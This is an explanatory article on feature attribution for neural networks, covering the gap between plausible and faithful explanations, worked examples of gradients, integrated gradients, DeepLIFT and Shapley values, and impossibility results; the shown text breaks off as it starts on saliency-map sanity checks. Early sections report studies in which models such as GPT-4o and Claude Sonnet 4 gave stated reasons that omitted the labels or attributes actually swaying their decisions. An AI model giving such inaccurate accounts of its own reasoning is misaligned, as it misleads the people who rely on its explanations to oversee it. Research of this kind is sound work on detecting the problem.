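# Feature attribution as a basis for faithful explanations of neural networks

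## What it takes for an explanation to describe a model's computation

To explain a single output of a neural network, feature attribution methods score how much each part of the input, such as each word of a text or each pixel of an image, contributed to that output. Some methods score internal parts of the network instead. Developers use the scores to find out why a model makes mistakes. Researchers have also begun to use them to produce natural language explanations, which give the reasons for an output in ordinary sentences. Both uses assume that the scores match what the network computed.

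An example shows why that assumption needs checking. Suppose a classifier labels answers from a technical-support forum as helpful or unhelpful. The helpful answers in its training data often contained bold text, and the classifier has come to rely on that. It labels the answer "Restart the router, because its address has expired", with the first three words in bold, as helpful. The written explanation that comes with the label is that the answer gives a concrete fix and a reason for it. Most readers would accept this. But removing the bold type changes the label to unhelpful, while deleting the reason leaves the label unchanged.

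Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The forum explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which they argue may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction.

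Some models do respond to formatting cues of this kind. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that contained a formatting pattern, removed the pattern, and had models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. A model unaffected by formatting would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, counting ties as half. Those models are now old, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists bold text, exclamation marks and length among the cues that can be preferred by reward models, which score answers so that a language model can learn from the scores. Human preference data give models many opportunities to learn such rules. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a public set of human preference comparisons, without testing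 any models, for features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Most of the features it found were structural: length, the number of list items, and counts of formatting markers.

Real models can also give misleading explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better answer and give a short reason. On a set of 100 question-answering pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. None of the justifications mentioned the labels. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness, which are roughly the qualities a reader would expect a judge to consider.

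### Networks, attributions and heatmaps

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs one or more numbers. When the input is text, the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, a stack of layers then updates the vector at each position in the text. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Layers also contain attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, attention computes non-negative weights that sum to one, called attention weights, and mixes in information from other positions in those proportions. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector *h* and a stored vector *W* for each possible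 output *y*. The result, ℓ = *h* · *W*, is the output's logit, a raw score that the model then converts into a probability.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the standard definition of an attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a network *F*, an input *x* = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline *x′*, it is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction *F*(*x*). The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or embeddings of all zeros. Sundararajan et al. justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Software usually displays the scores for an input's tokens or pixels as colours over the text or image, so the full set of scores is called a heatmap.

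Suppose the forum classifier follows a very simple rule,

logit = −1 + 3*b* + 0.2*r*,

where *b* is 1 if the answer contains bold text and 0 otherwise, and *r* is 1 if it gives a reason. The router answer has both, so its logit is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90 for "helpful". Take as baseline a plain answer with no reason, whose logit is −1. The bold type then receives an attribution of 3 and the reason 0.2. They add up to 3.2, the full difference between the two logits, a property that goes by the name of completeness. Without the bold type the probability falls to 0.31. Without the reason it only falls to 0.88.

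In a linear rule like this, anyone can read the contributions off the coefficients. A network has no such coefficients, and the nearest substitute is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input at the current input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient multiplied by the input value a reasonable starting point for an attribution method. It is only a starting point because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen if an input were removed, and in a network these two effects can differ greatly.

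*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that quite different attention weights can produce the same or nearly the same prediction. The prediction therefore does not determine which set of weights is the explanation, which is a problem for the many papers that have presented attention weights as ready-made attributions.

Attributions can also go to parts inside the network, such as a layer, an attention component or a direction in the residual stream. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of attribution. It measures input attribution as the drop in the logit when a baseline replaces a token. For concept attribution, it splits the same logit into a sum of contributions from internal variables, each with a human-readable description, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. For the forum classifier, an input attribution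 could single out the bold markers, and an internal one could show where the network represents them. *SteerRM* (2026) reports something similar for real reward models. It finds that features in the early layers encode formatting cues, and that suppressing those features makes the models less sensitive to format without retraining. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily use a feature just because the feature can be read from an internal vector. It is much better evidence of use if changing the feature also changes the output.

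### From computation to scores, and from scores to text

When a written explanation draws on attributions, the scores must reflect the model's computation and the text must reflect the scores. Either requirement can fail while the other is met.

An explanation can go wrong in the step from computation to scores. An attribution method might put its highest score on "because" and a score near zero on the bold markers. The sentence "the label rests mainly on the word *because*" would then describe the heatmap accurately but still be wrong about the classifier. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tests five attribution methods on small recurrent networks whose weights were set by hand, so that their behaviour was fully known. All five produced erroneous heatmaps. Methods also contradict one another on ordinary trained models. In an example from *Will You Find These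 Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), four common methods score the same film-review sentence for the same classifier. The token "eastwood" is the most important under one method, the least important under two others, and in between under the fourth. Some disagreement is legitimate, since methods may define importance differently, but a developer who wants to know whether the classifier reacts to actors' names cannot tell from these scores.

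Suppose the heatmap correctly gives the bold type a score of 3 and the reason a score of 0.2. A language model asked to put this into words may still write that the answer "explains the cause of the problem clearly". *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that narratives from language models can distort otherwise faithful attributions by over-interpreting them, leaving things out or inventing causal claims. A subtler form of this problem appears in Madsen and colleagues' work on concepts, where an internal variable described as "sports" may also carry information about gender. Its score then correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but the description covers only part of what the variable represents.

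Many written explanations are not based on attribution scores, because the model produces its reasons along with its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues see little reason to trust these as introspection, since the same process generates both the text and the answer, and the text is generated without access to information about that process. Attributions can still provide an external check on such explanations if the attributions are themselves sound. When an explanation is written from scores, testing only the finished text will often reveal a problem, but not whether it lies in the scores or the wording.

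### Testing faithfulness without a list of true reasons

Nobody has a list of a trained network's true reasons to check an explanation against. Human judgment can't replace that list, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

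A useful test must be able to refute the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this condition independence. Researchers have found three general ways to meet it.

The most common test of whether an explanation describes a model's computation is intervention, which means changing an input or an internal value and observing the effect on the output. If a heatmap ranks certain tokens highest, deleting them should lower the model's confidence, and keeping only them should preserve the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes these as the standard tests for highlighted text, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Intervention can also test the reasons a model states itself. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked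 models to list the words without which they could not classify a text, blanked out those words, and asked for the classification again in a fresh session. For the largest Llama 2 model, the lists held up on two of the four datasets, but not on film reviews.

Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything the model met in training, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the deleted words mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated this effect from faults in the model or the attribution method. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a large language model may still predict a review's sentiment after all the sentiment words are removed, and that removing a comma can change an answer. They conclude that such tests do not suit these models. That seems too strong, at least for interventions that swap one natural text for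 another over many inputs. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, build pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute and look for a consistent shift in the model's decisions. In a loan-approval task with 2,500 inputs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. Sensitivity to stray commas would add noise to this comparison but would not obviously shift the result in one direction.

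Another way is to use networks whose computation is at least partly known. Hao set the weights of networks by hand, so their computation is fully known, though a method that fails on them might still do better on a trained network. Bastings and colleagues inserted new tokens into part of a real dataset, let those tokens determine the label, and trained ordinary classifiers on the full dataset. The resulting models scored at least 99.7% on test texts where only the inserted tokens indicated the label, while models without that training scored 50%, the level of chance. The trained models must therefore have used the inserted tokens on those texts, and a good heatmap should rank these tokens at the top. Some of the most popular configurations of attribution methods did poorly at this, even for simple rules. However, this approach can only test whether a method finds the rule that the experimenters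 planted.

The remaining approach tests whether an explanation helps predict behaviour. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and guess the model's output. Someone who has learned that bold type decides the label will do well on new forum answers, while someone who has learned that reasons decide it will be wrong about every plain-type answer that gives a reason. An explanation's simulatability is the extent to which it helps someone predict the model's answers to other inputs. Madsen and colleagues (2026) use a version without people, in which the attribution must predict how much an intervention will change the logit, to within a fixed tolerance, before anyone runs it. Successful prediction still doesn't prove that the explanation matches the model's process, because two networks can compute the same answers in different ways.

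No method will pass any of these tests perfectly. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and every method will have inputs on which its explanation doesn't match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that searching for a single counterexample is unproductive, and that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. Most of the tests above already give a score rather than a pass or fail.

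### Which inputs mattered, and what the model did with them

Even a perfect heatmap can leave out how a model uses the highlighted tokens. In one of the rules that Bastings and colleagues planted, the label depends on the order of two marker tokens, A and B, that both appear in the text. If A comes before B, the label is negative, and if B comes before A, it is positive. The correct heatmap highlights A and B in both cases, so it doesn't show that their order determines the label.

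Sun describes a related gap in fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The output often depends on the same name appearing in both, and separate scores for the two occurrences do not show that they match. Methods that score pairs of tokens or phrases show that two parts of the text jointly affected the output, though not necessarily how.

A high score on the bold markers could mean that the forum classifier favors any bold text, favors bold text only at the start of an answer, or counts asterisks (the symbols that produce bold type in many forums). The heatmap doesn't show which of these is true, so it isn't enough to support a claim such as "the classifier prefers answers that begin with a phrase in bold." To support that claim, someone would have to move the bold phrase to the end of the answer and see whether the label changes, or look inside the network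 for the part that responds to position.

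## Saturation and cancellation in two small networks

An input can change a network's output and still receive an attribution of zero. Two networks small enough to work out by hand show two ways this can happen. Each has two inputs and one nonlinear unit, a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Both networks output 0 at the baseline, (0, 0). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used both networks to motivate DeepLIFT, an attribution method.

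The first network computes

*f*(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

A forum classifier would behave like this if it gave full credit for either bold text (x₁) or a bulleted list (x₂), and no extra credit for having both. For an answer with both, the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

The second network computes

*g*(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂) = min(x₁, x₂).

This network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, like a classifier that scores an answer by the worse of its diagnosis (x₁) and its proposed fix (x₂). For the input (3, 2), the ReLU outputs 1, so the network outputs 3 − 1 = 2.

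### Gradients and deletion

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient itself, ∂f/∂xᵢ, as the score for input *i*. Gradient times input multiplies this by the distance from the baseline:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The paper also shows that the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient × input in piecewise linear networks.

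In the first network at (1, 1), the ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0. Small changes to either input leave it at 0, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input. Deleting either input alone also changes nothing, because *f*(0, 1) and *f*(1, 0) are both 1, the same as *f*(1, 1). All three methods therefore give the bold text and the list zero importance, although only these two inputs could have raised the output from 0 at the baseline to 1. The gradient methods fail because of saturation, in which an input matters but a small change to it no longer changes the output. Deletion fails for a related reason, since either input alone keeps the output at 1, and their effect appears only when both are deleted.

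The second network shows cancellation, the loss of a real contribution because effects of opposite sign are added together. At (3, 2), x₁ affects the output by two routes. The direct route has a slope of 1 and the route through the ReLU has a slope of −1, so the gradient for x₁ is 0. The gradient for x₂ is 1, so gradient times input gives (0, 2) and x₁ gets no credit. Deleting x₁ does reveal its effect this time, since *g*(0, 2) = 0. But *g*(3, 0) is also 0, so each deletion lowers the output by 2, and the two drops add up to 4 when the output was only 2.

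Gradient times input can also give far too much credit. Suppose a unit with one input computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01 it outputs 0.01 and has a slope of 1, so gradient times input is 10.01, about a thousand times the output. The difference of −10 comes from the unit's bias, the constant it adds to its input, which a heatmap of the inputs can't show. Just below x = 10 the score is 0, so a tiny increase in x can raise it by more than 10. Shrikumar and colleagues found this problem in practice in networks trained to recognise motifs, which are short patterns in DNA. Scores from gradient times input jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a motif moderately well and then barely rose for better matches, so weak matches could receive far too much credit.

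### Averaging the gradient

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α is the fraction of the distance covered so far.

In the first network, the line consists of the points (α, α), and the output along it is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 1 gives each input a score of 0.5.

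In the second network the line consists of the points (3α, 2α). The first input is larger than the second at every point beyond the baseline, so the ReLU is active and the gradient is (0, 1) at each of them. The average gradient is therefore also (0, 1), and the scores are 3 · 0 = 0 and 2 · 1 = 2, the same as for gradient times input.

The integral therefore recovers a slope from earlier on the path that has since disappeared. It can't recover x₁'s contribution in the second network, because the gradient adds the two routes together at every point on the path. The second network has no biases, so doubling both inputs doubles the output, and the gradient is the same everywhere on a line out from zero. For any ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same scores as gradient times input. In the first network, the bias of 1 creates the bend halfway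 along the path.

Integrated gradients also fixes the threshold case. As x goes from 0 to 10.01, the slope of max(0, x − 10) is 1 for only the last 0.01 units, so the score is 0.01, equal to the output.

SmoothGrad averages gradients too, but over noisy copies of the input:

SGᵢ = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + ε) over random noise ε.

SmoothGrad needs no baseline. Its heatmaps look much cleaner than those of the plain gradient, although Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, find its rationale perplexing. In the first network, the noise matters only when it pushes x₁ + x₂ below 1. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 on each input, that happens about 1.3% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives (0.013, 0.013). In the second network, the noise must reverse the order of x₁ and x₂, which is equally rare, and the scores are (0.013, 0.987).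 Raising the variance to 1 gives (0.24, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.76). Enough noise therefore reveals the hidden inputs, but only by averaging in gradients at inputs quite unlike the one being explained. SmoothGrad is better at smoothing sudden jumps, and its score rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold at 10.

### DeepLIFT and Shapley values

DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of whole differences. Write Δ for the difference between a value at the input and the same value at the baseline. For a nonlinear unit with input *z* and output *h*, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the multiplier

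m = Δh / Δz.

In a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. Multipliers combine across layers as gradients do under the chain rule, and an input's score is its Δxᵢ times its combined multiplier.

In the first network, the ReLU's input goes from 1 at the baseline to −1, so Δz = −2. Its output goes from 1 to 0, so Δh = −1 and the multiplier is 1/2. Each input enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, and the network subtracts the ReLU's output, which contributes another factor of −1. The combined multiplier is (−1) · (1/2) · (−1) = 1/2, and each input scores 0.5. For the threshold unit, the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, which gives the correct score of 0.01. But in the second network, the ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 1, the same as the slope, and the Rescale rule gives x₁ a score of 3 − 3 = 0 and x₂ a score of 2.

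DeepLIFT has another rule, RevealCancel, for this situation. It splits Δz into a positive part Δz⁺ and a negative part Δz⁻. It then measures the effect of each part twice, once on its own and once after the other part is already in place, and takes the average. With r for the ReLU and z₀ for the ReLU's input at the baseline, the positive part's effect is

Δh⁺ = ½[r(z₀ + Δz⁺) − r(z₀)] + ½[r(z₀ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − r(z₀ + Δz⁻)].

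The formula for Δh⁻ is the same with the signs swapped. In the second network, z₀ = 0, the positive part is 3 (from x₁), and the negative part is −2 (from x₂). So Δh⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 2, and Δh⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −1. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so the attributions are 3 − 2 = 1 for x₁ and 0 + 1 = 1 for x₂. In the first network, both inputs push the ReLU in the same direction, so there are no opposing contributions to separate and RevealCancel gives the same attributions as Rescale.

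This average over two orders is a small version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Applied to a network, it starts from the baseline, switches the inputs one by one to their actual values, and records how much the output changes at each switch. The score is the average change over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ over subsets S without *i* of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S and *i* switched on) − f(S switched on)].

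Two inputs can be switched on in only two orders. In the second network, switching on x₁ first adds *g*(3, 0) − *g*(0, 0) = 0, and x₂ then adds 2. In the other order, x₂ adds 0 and x₁ then adds 2, so each input adds 1 on average. In the first network, whichever input is switched on first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each adds 0.5 on average.

SHAP is the usual name for this approach in machine learning. It typically averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. Since *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, software estimates the values from a sample of them. Sundararajan and colleagues note that inputs with some features switched on and others off may not resemble anything in the training data. They also point out that even one ordering takes *n* runs of the network, while integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

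| Method | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (3, 2) | Complete in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | No |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | No |
| Deleting one input at a time | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | No |
| SmoothGrad, noise variance 0.1 | (0.013, 0.013) | (0.013, 0.987) | No |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 2) | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 2) | Yes |
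| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Output minus baseline output | 1 | 2 | |

Trained networks can show the same pattern. Shrikumar and colleagues generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and trained a network on several tasks. One task was to detect whether two particular motifs were both present, which resembles the second network because neither motif is enough alone. In some sequences that contained both, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all gave one motif a total score of zero or less. Applying RevealCancel to the network's fully connected layer corrected this. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input at choosing pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. The researchers took this as a sign that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon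 in that dataset. RevealCancel still did best, so cancellation may matter even where saturation is rare. These results come from DeepLIFT's inventors and from small convolutional networks, but language models have versions of both problems too.

DeepLIFT is fast, but its scores can depend on how a network is written. The networks r(r(x₁) − 1 − r(x₂)) and r(r(x₁ − 1) − r(x₂)) give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, however, the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect and require implementation invariance, meaning that networks with identical outputs must receive identical attributions. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement, and so do SmoothGrad and SHAP, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. But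 a method that meets it can't distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal steps, which is a limitation if the explanation is meant to describe those steps.

### Completeness and the choice of baseline

The forum classifier's scores of 3 and 0.2 were complete, which in symbols means

a₁ + … + aₙ = *F*(x) − *F*(x′).

Integrated gradients are complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up slopes along a path gives the total change. Shapley values are complete because the changes in each ordering of the inputs add up to the total, and DeepLIFT is complete by construction. Completeness gives scores a unit, so a score of 0.5 in the first network means half of the rise from 0 to 1. A gradient of 0.5 can't be read this way.

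The property also exposes numerical errors. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the path. For the threshold unit at 10.01, if the sum uses 20 points including the endpoint, the slope is 1 at the endpoint and 0 at the rest. The estimated score is then 10.01/20 ≈ 0.5, while the true score is 0.01. The estimate is still 0.033 with 300 points, and falls to 0.01 with 1,000. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the change in output, and to add points if the two don't match.

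Their proof of completeness turned out to need stronger conditions than they gave. They assumed only that the network has a gradient almost everywhere, but the path may lie entirely on points where it has none. In the second network, for example, the line from the baseline to (2, 2) runs along x₁ = x₂, where the function has a crease and the gradient doesn't exist.

Even when completeness holds, it fixes only the total of the scores, so (0, 2), (1, 1) and (−5, 7) are all valid ways to divide 2 between two inputs. Deng and colleagues argue that the attribution problem is not well defined because there are infinitely many such divisions. Completeness can also make an input's score shrink when only another input changes. Suppose a network adds two inputs and converts the sum to a probability, which is 0.5 at the baseline. If the first input is 100 and the second is 0, the probability is almost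 1 and the first input scores 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each input scores 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the logit, which has no upper limit.

Changing the baseline can change how credit is divided between the inputs, as well as the total. In the second network, (0, 1) gives an output of 0, just like (0, 0), so the total is the same for both baselines. The path from (0, 1) to (3, 2) is (3α, 1 + α). In the first half of the path, x₁ is smaller and the gradient is (1, 0). In the second half, the gradient is (0, 1). Integrated gradients therefore gives 3 · ½ = 1.5 to x₁ and 1 · ½ = 0.5 to x₂, so x₁ now gets three quarters of the credit, when it got none with the baseline (0, 0). Shapley values with the new baseline are also (1.5, 0.5).

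Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. They add the second condition because an image altered imperceptibly to fool the network could also have an output near zero, and if it were the baseline, the scores would partly reflect the alteration. They defend all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no actual word, by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

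No baseline is neutral for every purpose. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network identifies a cat by its black fur. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues use either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores across the copies. They suggest choosing a baseline by asking what the user wants to measure differences against. Averaging over several baselines, as SHAP does, makes it less likely that one odd baseline determines the scores, but the user still has to choose the set.

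### Whether (1, 1) is the right answer

Shrikumar and colleagues consider (0, 2) misleading for the second network because the zero score for x₁ hides that x₂ would have contributed nothing if x₁ had been 0. The scores from integrated gradients are also fragile here. They are (0, 2) at the input (2.01, 2) and (1.99, 0) at (1.99, 2). This small decrease in x₁ moves all the credit from x₂ to x₁, whereas Shapley values barely change.

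There is also a good case for (0, 2). Someone who wants to improve this answer's rating should work on the fix, because raising x₂ from 2 to 2.5 adds 0.5 to the output while raising x₁ adds nothing, which the scores (1, 1) don't show. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the same function at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which they called the critical variable, and Shapley values divide it equally. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

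Their axioms don't settle the matter. One of them, symmetry preservation, requires equal scores for interchangeable inputs only when their values are equal, and here they are 3 and 2. Mathematicians have proved that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain lists of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, however, that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The two answers differ because the methods use different paths. Raising x₁ to 3 and then x₂ to 2 gives (0, 2), and raising them in the opposite order gives (2, 0). Shapley values average the results of these two paths. Integrated gradients follows a straight line along which x₁ stays larger, so it gives the same result as the first path.

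The attributions (0, 2) and (1, 1) are therefore better treated as answers to different questions. The first shows which input the output followed on the way from the baseline, and the second shows how much each input added, averaged over the possible orders. They support different explanations, such as "the fix limited the rating" and "the diagnosis and the fix both contributed".

The scores (1, 1) don't justify the stronger sentence "the rating needed both". The additive rule x₁/3 + x₂/2 also receives (1, 1) at (3, 2), and there each input contributes regardless of the other. At (1, 1), min(x₁, x₂) requires both inputs, while min(1, x₁ + x₂) requires only one. Both functions have Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5), because Shapley values average an input's effect when the other is present with its effect when the other is absent. Deletion distinguishes the two functions, since removing one input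 lowers the output by 1 in the first and by 0 in the second.

Revealing opposing effects isn't always desirable either. Suppose a unit computes max(0, z − 10) and receives +12 from one input and −8 from another. The total of 4 is below the threshold, so the unit outputs 0. The Rescale rule gives both inputs 0, while RevealCancel gives them +1 and −1. Those scores are informative if the negative input stopped the unit from firing, but they add noise to the heatmap if everything below the threshold is noise. In the DNA experiments, RevealCancel gave cleaner results when it was used only in the fully connected layer and Rescale was kept in the convolutional layers, which served to detect motifs.

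Another objection, made in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, is that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and many other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. For example, a model can subtract the reading of a sensor that records only background noise from that of a second sensor that picks up both the signal and the noise. The objection confuses the model with the data. A high score for the noise sensor would be misleading about the data, because the sensor's reading alone carries no information about the signal, but it would correctly describe the model, which does use that sensor.

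### What complete scores cannot tell a user

Many people use attributions to answer practical questions, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would improve the model's decision, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

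The class consists of all methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval the user asks about. It also assumes that the models the user can't rule out in advance include ones with any of the behaviours in question inside the interval and simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

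A user wants to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input, for instance whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The user may apply any rule to the attributions, including a random one. The rule's success rate for each behaviour is the probability that it correctly recognises that behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it. Under the theorem, the two success rates add up to at most 1, which a user can already achieve by ignoring the attributions and tossing a fair coin.

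An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is at x = 3, the baseline is 0, and the question is how the model behaves between x = 2.5 and x = 3.5. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to be *F*(3) − *F*(0). One model falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 2.5, then rises with slope 1, passing through 0 at x = 3. A second model is its mirror image, rising to 0.5 and then falling through 0 at x = 3. Both get a score of 0, although the first rises throughout the interval and the second falls. A third model that is 0 everywhere also gets 0. Adjusting the function outside the interval can give any behaviour inside it any score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can be the sum of one such function per feature.

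The first small network shows a mild form of the same problem. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 at (1, 1), even though small changes to either input don't affect the output. These scores are a sensible account of what contributed to the rise from the baseline, but they mislead a user who wants to know whether a small change would matter. For that question, the zero gradient is correct. Integrated gradients handles saturation by including slopes far from the point being explained, which also makes its scores unreliable for predicting the effect of small changes there.

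The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish whether the bad models occur in practice. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues first considered very simple families of curves. For ax² − x at x = 1, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline distribution centred on zero with variance between 1/2 and 1, a complete score has the opposite sign to the slope at least 28% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied features by up to 10% of their range to check whether raising a feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

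SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. For integrated gradients, a baseline of all zeros was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input, did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results may be of little use for judging heatmaps as people use them, because the experimenters treated single pixels as features and readers usually look at whole regions.

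In a purely additive model, a complete and linear score exactly predicts the effect of removing a word, because it equals the effect of moving that feature to its baseline. This is not guaranteed when inputs interact, as they do in both small networks.

Later papers find problems with feature attribution under other assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. This would help in the two small networks, where the pair would score 1 and 2 respectively and the score wouldn't need to be divided between the two features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when some features are collinear, or close to linear combinations of others.

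Bilodeau and colleagues also note that most attribution methods recover a linear model correctly, and that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, they advise users to define the question precisely and then test it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, enough random samples will detect any sensitivity above a given size with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect more than 90% of the time. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

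## Heatmaps that stay the same when the weights are randomised

An experimenter can check a heatmap by running the model on altered inputs, or by keeping the input and altering the model. If they replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap can't be a result of what the network learned in training.

Bold text stands out, so a method that highlights whatever stands out would mark the bold words in the router answer. This heatmap would happen to be right for the forum classifier, but the method would produce the same one for a classifier that ignores bold text. Randomising the weights exposes such a method because its heatmap stays the same. This tests the step from computation to scores, before anyone puts the scores into words.

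### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers, where heatmaps are usually called saliency maps. They had noticed that some popular methods produce pictures very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data.

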